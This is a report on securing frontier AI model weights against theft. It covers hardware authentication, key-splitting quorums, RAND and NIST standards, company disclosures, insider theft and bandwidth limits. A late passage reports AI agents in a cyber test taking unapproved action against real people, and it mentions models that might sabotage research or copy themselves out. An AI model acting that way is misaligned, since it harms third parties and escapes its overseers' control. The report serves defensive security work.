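Using different suppliers helps more, provided that no supplier makes enough tokens to meet the threshold. With two suppliers and five holders, one supplier must provide at least three tokens, so a flaw in its product could still give an attacker access to the weights. With three suppliers, the laboratory can divide the tokens two, two and one. If each supplier independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the total risk is about 0.4 percent, less than half the risk with one supplier.

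A laboratory that buys security keys from two suppliers should check that the chips and cryptographic software also come from different makers. EUCLEAK affected both Yubico and Swissbit keys because both contained Infineon's software, so buying both brands would not have protected a laboratory against it.

Giving a researcher two keys from different makers weakens security if either key is enough to log in, because an attacker can choose the weaker one. The laboratory may do better to give her two keys of the best model it can find, and to mix makers only for approvals that need several people.

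The same reasoning applies to software, places and staff. Brainard and colleagues suggested running Blue and Red on different operating systems and, for stronger protection, in different organisations, so that one dishonest insider or one deceived employee couldn't expose both. Thiergart and colleagues apply the idea to links between data centres, where traffic passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so an attacker has to defeat both to read it. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. Eight truly independent layers may be impossible to build, since several layers tend to share the same managers, electricians and software libraries.

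### Losing the key instead

Each extra holder that a thief has to compromise reduces by one the number of holders the laboratory can safely lose. The table gives the chances with five shares, assuming each independently has a 5 percent chance of theft and a 5 percent chance of destruction.

| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets enough | Chance that too few survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
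| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Shamir recommended setting the threshold at just over half the shares. With five shares and a threshold of three, the laboratory can lose any two and still recover the key, and a thief who gets any two learns nothing about it. If the laboratory keeps two shares at one site, two at another and one at a third, a burglary or fire at a single site is not enough to steal or destroy the key.

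Theft of weights is usually worse than loss, because the laboratory can repeat lost training from an earlier checkpoint but can't recover a stolen copy. Requiring four of five key shares to decrypt the weights may therefore be better for a checkpoint that the laboratory can recreate, while the only copy of a finished model needs more protection against loss.

At SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key. If the password or security key is lost, the data is lost too, with no exceptions. This is harsh, but it removes the recovery routes that attackers look for. Even an honest administrator who can bypass the quorum in an emergency can be deceived or threatened into doing so.

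Spare shares seem compatible with this policy, because using them requires as many holders as any other access, but a sealed envelope containing the whole key would clearly violate it. The laboratory should also test the shares regularly by decrypting a harmless file, since a damaged share is easy to replace while enough others still work.

A laboratory that can't risk losing a finished model can keep two encrypted copies, each under its own key and its own three-of-five quorum. If the two copies have independent holders, the figures in the table give about a 0.0001 percent chance of losing both. The chance that a thief can open at least one roughly doubles, to 0.23 percent. The second copy needs guards, modules and approvers as good as those for the first, because a thief needs to open only one copy.

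## What do standards require, and what do AI companies do?

AI companies can largely decide for themselves how their staff log in. The closest thing to a common standard is the set of benchmarks in RAND's 2024 report, which list the measures that should stop each class of attacker. RAND did not intend them as a standard, and a company may achieve the same protection by other means.

### Authentication at each security level

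Each level includes everything in the levels below it, so the table shows only what changes.

| Level | What a person must present | Who must agree | What protects the decryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A password and a code from a text message or app | One authorized person | No specific rule |
| SL2 | A FIDO security key, used again after about 60 seconds | One authorized person | The key requires authentication |
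| SL3 | As at SL2 | Two or more people for sensitive code and full copies | Dedicated machines hold the key |
| SL4 | Stronger passwords, on a device that the network has checked | As at SL3, with a delay for code changes | The key never leaves a trusted execution environment |
| SL5 | As at SL4, with a second authorized person in the room | Several people for anything that leaves the isolated network | Nobody can recover a lost key |

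At SL1, every account with sensitive access needs two factors, and a log records which account opened the weights and when, which helps a laboratory find out whose login a thief used. RAND's figures suggest that these factors are weak even against amateurs, since the phishing service it prices at $400 a month fits within an amateur's budget of $1,000.

SL2 introduces a hardware requirement for what RAND calls sensitive interactions, which include opening the weights directly, working with code that can reach them, and changing settings that affect security. Anyone doing these things must use a security key, either every time or whenever a short period (RAND's example is 60 seconds) has passed since their last authentication.

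The 60-second rule limits what a thief can do with a stolen session, provided the server also stops transfers already running. But a researcher who did something sensitive every five minutes would have to touch her key 96 times in an eight-hour day, so the rule works best where sensitive interactions are rare.

At SL2, the keys that decrypt the weights must also depend on authentication, so the benchmark requires cryptographic enforcement, not just software checks. RAND suggests generating the keys from a password, another authentication device or both. A password alone would satisfy this wording, although it is the weakest of the three choices. The SL2 benchmark has no separate rule for servers that restart unattended.

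RAND and NIST disagree about regular password changes. RAND's examples for SL2 include passwords with at least 60 bits of randomness, or about ten random characters, changed every several months. NIST says servers must not force regular changes, because people tend to respond with small, predictable variations. NIST's rule seems better for a laboratory that uses security keys, where a stolen password alone should not give access to anything.

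#### From SL3, the token matters less

SL3 is the first level meant to stop dishonest employees, against whom tokens do little. RAND therefore limits how many people have access:

- Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, through an interface that restricts how much data comes out.

- Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.

- Up to 20 may make copies.

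Access permissions lapse unless someone renews them. Each full copy of the weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. If twenty people have two security keys each, a laboratory can enrol all 40 keys in person. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

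RAND also wants outside testers at SL3 to start with an employee's credentials and pay special attention to the authentication system. Such testing reveals more than counting how many staff have tokens, because the testers can look for ways to get in without one.

SL4 adds little to what a person must present to log in. Passwords and keys need at least 128 random bits, which for a password means about ten words picked at random from a list of 7,776. The larger change is that RAND wants the key that encrypts the weights to be generated inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, and to stay there. A researcher's hardware token then can't release the key to anyone, but it still protects the weights indirectly by controlling who can change the code that runs in the protected area.

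At SL4, RAND also bans phones, USB sticks and other digital devices from the area around the weights, so staff can't use an authenticator app there. A USB security key would need an exemption, and the laboratory might do best to keep it in that area permanently.

At SL5, people do almost all work with the weights on site, and nobody works alone. For models that serve customers, RAND proposes storing the weights in a machine similar to a hardware security module. The machine would let people run or fine-tune the model but would have no function for exporting it, so a thief with a stolen token could at most use the model. When RAND wrote its report, no such machine existed, and RAND considered SL5 out of reach.

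### Where codes, passkeys and security keys rank

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) define three authentication assurance levels, AAL1 to AAL3, which give basic, high and very high confidence that the right person is logging in. The guidelines apply to US government services, but any company may use them.

| Login method | Highest level it can reach |
|---|---|
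| Password alone | AAL1 |
| Security key alone, with only a touch | AAL1 |
| Password with a code from a text message, app or code token | AAL2 |
| Code token that needs a PIN before it shows a code | AAL2 |
| Synced passkey | AAL2 |
| Security key with a PIN or password | AAL3, if the private key cannot leave the device |

Hardware tokens that generate one-time codes can't meet AAL3, NIST's highest authentication assurance level, which requires phishing resistance and public-key cryptography. Synced passkeys have both but still don't qualify, because AAL3 prohibits private keys that can leave the device.

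AAL2 still allows codes, but the server must also offer at least one phishing-resistant method. Temoshok and colleagues set a stricter rule for federal agencies, which must require phishing-resistant logins for their staff, contractors and partners. A laboratory should follow the stricter rule for anyone who can access its weights.

The factors expected at SL1 correspond to AAL2, and a laboratory at SL2 can reach AAL3 by using a suitable security key with a password or PIN. The two scales differ much more on how long a login should last. Temoshok and colleagues allow an AAL3 session to run for up to 12 hours and recommend ending it after 15 minutes of inactivity. In 12 hours, a thief with a stolen session and a 100-megabit connection could copy 540 gigabytes, more than a quarter of a two-terabyte checkpoint. The inactivity limit wouldn't stop a thief who was copying data throughout. RAND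 covers this case with a fresh check for sensitive actions.

AAL3 has two other gaps that matter against a foreign intelligence agency. NIST recommends but does not require that devices resist side-channel attacks such as EUCLEAK. The guidelines also aren't meant to stop an employee from willingly lending someone her key and PIN. Temoshok and colleagues note that very few technical controls can detect or prevent this.

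*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with other agencies in 2024, recommends phishing-resistant logins and monitoring for fraudulent login attempts. It also recommends encrypting model weights and storing the encryption keys in a hardware security module.

### Two lists of controls from 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out a framework of 262 controls for reaching SL3, covering 31 attack methods that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures, which includes a family of controls for identification and authentication. RAND expects that a company can adopt the framework step by step within 6 to 12 months, so one that began on the publication date, 25 August 2026, would finish between late February and late August 2027.

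A numbered list is easier to audit than the 2024 benchmarks because an assessor can mark each control as met or missing. But the total could still be misleading, since a company that met 261 of the controls would be poorly defended if the one it missed was meant to stop a caller from enrolling a new token.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also builds on SP 800-53. It comes from a task force that includes security engineers from AI companies and wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, mainly covers things a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. Three of its requirements relate to authentication.

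The draft's first requirement is that two people approve the most sensitive commands, a rule called dual authorization. Each company decides which commands these are, with emphasis on those that involve the weights or their encryption keys. At least one of the two must hold the highest of five staff clearances, which Thiergart and colleagues describe as the closest a private company can come to government vetting. A company may enforce the rule by splitting a cryptographic secret or through an approval workflow. Splitting the secret is stronger because an attacker can't forge a missing share.

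The second requirement is that AI accelerators, the processors that run the model, prove their identities to one another before they exchange data, without relying on their host computers. Each accelerator does this by attestation, using an identity key from the factory. This is the only control in the draft's section on identification and authentication, and it applies to machines rather than people. Current products fall short of SL5. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor to isolate their memory, and that manufacturers don't claim to stop physical attacks.

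The third covers the encryption devices, from two suppliers, on each link between sites. Each device must have a cryptographic module validated at level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. AAL3 requires only level 1 for a person's security key. The difference is reasonable because one link may carry data from thousands of machines, but a key that can approve an export of weights may warrant level 3 too.

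Thiergart and colleagues leave user logins mostly to existing government baselines and plan to map these to SL5 in later versions. Leaving logins for later makes sense because a laboratory can hand out security keys within weeks but may wait years for a chip with new security features. Their draft still affects the choice of token, because it bans wireless devices from secure rooms and requires staff to remove or disable any radio in the equipment there. Many security keys contain a short-range radio for tapping against a phone, so a laboratory would have to choose models without one.

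The draft also bans interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights. Developers must test and sign all code before it runs there, so an attacker could also use the signing key to reach the weights. Using that key should require the same hardware tokens and approvals as exporting the weights.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer. It doesn't set a required level of security or specify what kind of login to use.

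The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the riskiest models, its security measures include multi-factor authentication for access to unreleased weights. Multi-factor authentication can use security keys, but it can also use login codes that attackers can relay, so a company could meet this part of the code of practice with a method that RAND considers adequate only for SL1.

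Reporting rules also determine what the public learns when authentication fails. SB 53, as adopted, treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for new legislation would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights. That definition is much better suited to weight theft, because the harm may appear months later, or not at all if the thief never uses the model.

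### What the companies say they do

Anthropic has described its measures in the most detail. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protections for the release of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic said at the time that it had more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights. The standard did not require protection against the most capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders", so a company can meet ASL-3 in full and still be vulnerable to a spy with authorized access.

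OpenAI wrote in 2024 that more than one person had to approve any grant of access to storage that held sensitive research weights. This rule covers the granting of access and doesn't necessarily require two people to approve each later use. A thief who takes over an account that already has access would not need a new grant.

Other companies have published goals more than methods. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security in line with RAND's levels, with higher levels for more dangerous models. Meta's 2025 framework promises to protect models at its highest risk level against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The phrase "commercially practicable" lets Meta decide how much inconvenience is too much. xAI stated in 2025 that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing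 critical information about its models. That statement does not show whether xAI's staff log in with security keys or with codes from a phone.

#### Admissions in August 2026

In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was not enough to stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level. A company's admission of weakness is usually better evidence than its claim of strength, because it has little reason to invent a weakness. Anthropic's statement about other developers carries less weight than its admission, because it knows their systems far less well than its own.

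The risk report also describes a failure of access control. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes, and nobody took any weights.

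Security keys for every employee would not have prevented the contractors' unauthorized use of Mythos Preview, because a program that presents an API key doesn't log in as a person. But the contractors' interface could run the model and not export it, so they had no copy to keep using after Anthropic ended their access, which it could do the same day.

A second disclosure shows why even a company's honest statements need checking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its safety filters for 11 months and then had to revise an earlier risk rating. The gap concerned dangerous questions about biology and chemistry, not logins, but a company could overlook an old login page that accepts a password alone in the same way.

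### What outsiders have reported

The rating of OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3 comes from a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that cited two unnamed people. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* adds that Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' practices, said that neither was fully at SL3 and that their security was well below what defending against a state such as China would require.

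Neither company's reply disputed the rating, at least as other news outlets summarised them. ProtoThema reports that Anthropic called for more investment against state-backed attackers and said that protecting the most powerful models was a national security matter that needed government help. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic's reply is consistent with its August admission, while OpenAI's is general enough to fit a company at almost any security level.

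The rating alone is weak evidence about whether a company uses hardware tokens, because a company can fall short of SL3 in many ways. It might give all its staff security keys but let too many people copy weights, or lack a second layer of defence. According to Free Press Journal, Rosen suggested isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access. These suggestions don't include stronger logins, which is consistent with companies having already handled that easier part but doesn't prove that they have.

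Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that the government should require it. Isolation and tighter access slow a company's research while its competitors continue, but security keys cost tens of dollars each and take seconds to use, so competition is a poor reason to go without them.

#### Accounts from former OpenAI staff

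Two former employees have criticized OpenAI's security. William Saunders, a former researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods, he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in April 2024, said he had warned its board that the company was badly protected against theft by foreign states. OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had not dismissed him for the warning.

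Saunders gave his account to lawmakers, which makes it more credible than an anonymous remark, but he had already left OpenAI and was describing an earlier period, so the company may have fixed those flaws since. If he was right, better tokens would have done little to stop the engineers he had in mind, who could already log in. They would have helped against an outsider, who would have needed to impersonate only one of hundreds of employees.

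### What an assessor would have to try

Most of what determines whether a token protects the weights is invisible from outside. A company can truthfully announce that every employee has a security key while its help desk replaces lost keys after a telephone call. An assessor with access to the company's systems could test the important points directly:

- Log in to each system that leads to the weights without a security key, using old protocols, recovery pages and emergency accounts.

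- Telephone the help desk as an employee who has lost both keys.

- Ask for a decryption key with a valid session but no fresh signature.

- Change the key service's policy from a single administrator's account.

- Count the people and programs that can copy the weights, and compare the total with the list that the company keeps.

Companies have a legitimate reason not to publish details of how they protect their weights, since an attacker could use those details to plan a theft. RAND advises companies at SL4 to treat this information as sensitive. But an assessor could publish the result of each test without explaining how the system works, and could wait until the company had fixed any failure. The public would learn much more from these results than from a single number on a five-point scale.

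Support for outside access has grown within the industry. ProtoThema reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed letting independent evaluators into companies' internal systems to judge what the models can do and how well the safeguards work. To check authentication, those evaluators would need permission to attempt the logins themselves, because they can't find a forgotten account by reading a written policy.

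## How much of the theft risk would strong authentication remove?

A thief may be able to take the weights without logging in, even if an assessor finds no way to log in without a security key. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 attack routes in nine categories. By a rough sorting, strong authentication blocks two of them, slows six and does nothing about the other 30. But attackers use some routes far more often than others, so the benefit depends heavily on the attacker.

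### Sorting the 38 routes

RAND's experts scored each route for each class of attacker, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the top operations of leading states). A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80.

Below, we sort RAND's routes by whether, in our judgment, a thief would have to authenticate as an authorized person. RAND doesn't sort them this way. We assume that the laboratory requires a security key and PIN at login and again before the key service releases a decryption key.

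| Route that authentication affects | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Blocked, because a password alone opens nothing |
| Using exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | Blocked for passwords, though programs' credentials still work |
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Slowed: false login pages fail, but a help desk can still be fooled |
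| Expanding access after a break-in | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Slowed: each new account needs its own token |
| Stealing secrets that undermine a protocol | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Slowed: there are no seeds, but some signing keys remain |
| Weaker alternative logins | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Slowed: the laboratory has to find and close every one |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | Slowed: a recorded login is useless, but recorded data may not be |
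| Devices in other locations | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slowed: a stolen laptop still needs its owner's key and PIN |

On the remaining routes, the thief either never meets the token check or passes it with a valid token.

| Category | Route that authentication leaves open | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Known flaw, update not installed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
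| | Known flaw, no complete fix | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| | Newly discovered flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Large supply of undisclosed flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication method | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| | Deliberate back door | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | Flaw in the access control code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main defences | Wrong settings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
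| | Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Tampering with machine-learning suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Prompts that make a system run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Extracting the model through its outputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Training an imitation on its outputs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Access to data or networks | Reaching an isolated network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
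| | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access | Direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| | Planted portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| | Getting past door controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Raid by armed intruders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| | Seizure by an army | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
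| | Code and infrastructure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| | Vendors that hold sensitive information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Recruited or pressured people | Bribed or willing helpers | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| | Placing a candidate in a job | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| | Access the organisation has approved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

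Some of these placements are debatable. The table assumes that a thief who exploits a flaw does so on a server with decrypted weights in memory, where he doesn't need anyone to touch a security key. If the flaw is in a researcher's laptop, he may have to wait for her to touch hers. A forgotten copy of the weights is also safe if its decryption key requires a token, but forgotten copies tend to be ones made before such a rule existed.

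### What the scores imply for each attacker

Counting only the routes with at least a 40 percent chance of success (a score of 3 or more) gives a clearer picture.

| Attacker class | Routes scoring 3 or more | Blocked | Slowed | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| OC3 | 19 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| OC4 | 29 | 2 | 5 | 22 |
| OC5 | 36 | 2 | 6 | 28 |

Strong authentication affects two of an amateur's three best routes to stealing the weights, but only about a quarter of those open to a crime syndicate. If each of the amateur's three routes independently has a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5^3, or about 88 percent. If authentication stopped both affected routes, the chance would fall to 50 percent. A syndicate would still have 14 open routes. Even if each independently had only a 40 percent chance of working, the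 chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.6^14, or 99.9 percent.

That calculation overstates the syndicate's chances, since no operation tries everything and flaws in one company's defences tend to have common causes. RAND also counts an attack as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so the thief may need several successes in a row. But RAND agrees with the basic point that extra spending on defences against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

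The scores are also rough averages of expert opinion from 2024, and the experts disagreed more about spies and physical attacks than about ordinary hacking. They are for attacks on a target at SL1, which already has two-factor authentication of some kind. The high scores for social engineering therefore describe attacks on companies that use ordinary two-factor codes, and a laboratory that replaces codes with security keys should do better against these attacks.

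Evidence from real break-ins is more favourable to authentication, because most attackers take an easy route when they find one. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) for the year to August 2026. Among large organisations, 88 percent of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, flaws in public-facing applications, or exploitation of remote services. Security keys address phishing directly, along with much of the misuse of valid accounts. However, these were attacks on all kinds of organisations, and a thief who wants one particular model can't move on to an easier victim.

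### An employee with a valid token

RAND's experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Bribery and extortion both score 4 at OC3, the same as a newly discovered software flaw. Hardware authentication doesn't stop a bribed employee from using his own token.

Linwei Ding stole AI trade secrets while working as a software engineer at Google, uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, about Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of those chips into a supercomputer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), a judge upheld the theft convictions in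 August but threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit China's government. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year and is appealing, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

Stronger login checks would hardly have hindered him, because he had permission to use Google's network and would have passed any check with his own security key. If the rules had required a fresh touch for every file, he would have had to touch the key about three times a day.

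Requiring a second person's approval would have been a real obstacle, but engineers read technical documents all day and can't ask a colleague each time. According to the Justice Department's account in TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, Ding allegedly copied the files' contents into a notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which got past Google's software for detecting data leaks. The most useful rule would probably have been one that stopped company computers from sending anything to personal cloud accounts, which restricts what people may do after they authenticate rather than verifying who they are.

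Weights are easier to protect from someone like Ding. Terabytes of data are too large to paste into a notes program, and few people need to copy them, so a laboratory can require a second person to approve every export without stopping daily work.

Ding's case also shows that someone else can use a person's possession factor. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) reports that, according to prosecutors, another employee scanned Ding's access badge at his US office to make it look as if he was there while he was in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* describes the helper as an intern. A PIN wouldn't have stopped this, because Ding could have shared it, but a fingerprint check makes lending harder. A laboratory can also compare its records automatically to catch impossible combinations, such as one person entering an office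 in California and logging in from Beijing in the same hour. Google found the badge scans on surveillance footage only after Ding had resigned.

A security key does help investigators after a theft. If every sensitive request is signed with an employee's key and PIN, the employee can't easily blame someone who knew his password. It is less certain that this deters theft. The judge called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort" but sentenced him to less than a year, and a spy who leaves the country with the weights may never be tried.

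### When an attack costs $168

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

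Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, which used a network called Zero Energy that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has a single login system, a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each computer that looks for attacks. The models started with a connection to the network but no login credentials, and AISI had not planted any weaknesses. They had to obtain the password hash of the administrator who controls the research division's Windows computers. To do so, they researched the software, tested their own hypotheses and built tools.

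A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had expected the network to withstand every model released in 2026.

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.

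- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network or responding to the attack.

- A Windows feature that isolates login secrets was off, because it didn't work well in the simulation.

- The computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.

- An error in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip its outer defences.

The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result didn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. The test's goal was to control Windows computers, so it provides little evidence about attacks on a key service that releases decryption keys only to attested machines.

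Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty class.

Even so, RAND's scores for amateurs now look too low. RAND gives them less than a 20 percent chance of finding and using a new software flaw, but an amateur's $1,000 budget would pay for five typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs. Amateurs would still need a model without safeguards, and Haigh expects openly downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027. If amateurs then matched a crime syndicate's scores for running unauthorized code, the number of routes on which they score 3 or more would rise from three to five, and authentication would affect two of the five.

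Security keys may nevertheless prevent more attacks than before, even though they cover a smaller share of the total risk. AI also makes phishing easier, and a security key stops a well-written fake page as reliably as a clumsy one. techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. Haigh still recommends passkeys, along with fixing software flaws within hours.

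An AI model that works with staff credentials is also a possible insider, and a valid credential is weak evidence of its intentions, as it is of an employee's. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out as a distinct insider threat, although their draft has no measures specifically for it yet. AISI has disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests took sustained, unapproved action against real people and organisations.

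### Limiting how fast data can leave

An outbound bandwidth limit restricts how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights each second. It applies to everyone, including a thief with a valid token and an employee who has taken a bribe, so it still works after authentication has failed. The time needed to copy the weights is

time = size in bits / bits per second

Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits.

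| Outbound limit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days |

At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the weights before anyone reads the first alert, whereas limiting the transfer to 1 megabit a second would give the security team about six months to notice. Even if the team never noticed, the thief would end up with an old model. Haigh estimates that openly available models are four to six months behind the best in hacking ability, so by the time the copy was complete, the thief could perhaps download a similar model for free.

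A connection limited to 1 megabit a second can still carry far more text than a research team can read. If a token of output takes about four bytes, that is enough for roughly 31,000 tokens a second.

Limiting outgoing data is harder when the laboratory serves the public. A million people who each receive 50 tokens a second need 1.6 gigabits a second in total, and a connection that fast could carry out a 2-terabyte weight file in under three hours. The laboratory could give each group of servers its own low limit, but it would also have to watch the total, because a thief who controlled many groups could take a different piece of the file from each.

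RAND reports that experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and compatible with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and severely harmful to that work. Both sides could be right about different systems, since a limit that suits a research cluster would severely disrupt a popular chatbot.

A bandwidth limit also has to meet three conditions:

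- It must cover encrypted files, because no limit is low enough to hold back the 32-byte key.

- It must allow for compression. If a thief can shrink the file tenfold, 185 days becomes 18.5.

- It must not depend on software that the thief could change. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for limits in hardware, and Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit that holds even if every other measure fails.

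Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data. They mention carrying disks between sites once a day as one option. The disks also need guarding, because a two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

### What researchers give up

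Security keys take up very little of researchers' time. A researcher who makes 20 sensitive requests a day, at five seconds per touch, spends less than two minutes a day touching her key. She would lose far more time if she had to wait half an hour for one colleague's approval.

Lockouts also waste little working time overall, though they are infuriating for the person locked out. Suppose 500 people have one key each, 5 percent lose it in a year, and each of those people misses three working days while the laboratory checks their identity. That is 75 working days a year out of about 125,000, or 0.06 percent. Spare keys would prevent nearly all of this lost time.

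Isolation takes up much more staff time. If working on a restricted network made 100 researchers 5 percent slower, the laboratory would lose 1,250 working days a year. RAND says SL4 requires considerably greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Its experts argued most about the high-level measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

#### How few people should have access?

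One of those arguments was over whether the number of people with access should be cut to the low tens. Some experts thought this essential, while others thought it unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

One reason to give few people access is that the chance of at least one of them giving in to bribery or extortion rises with their number. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of giving in, independently of the others.

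| People with access | Chance that at least one gives in | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
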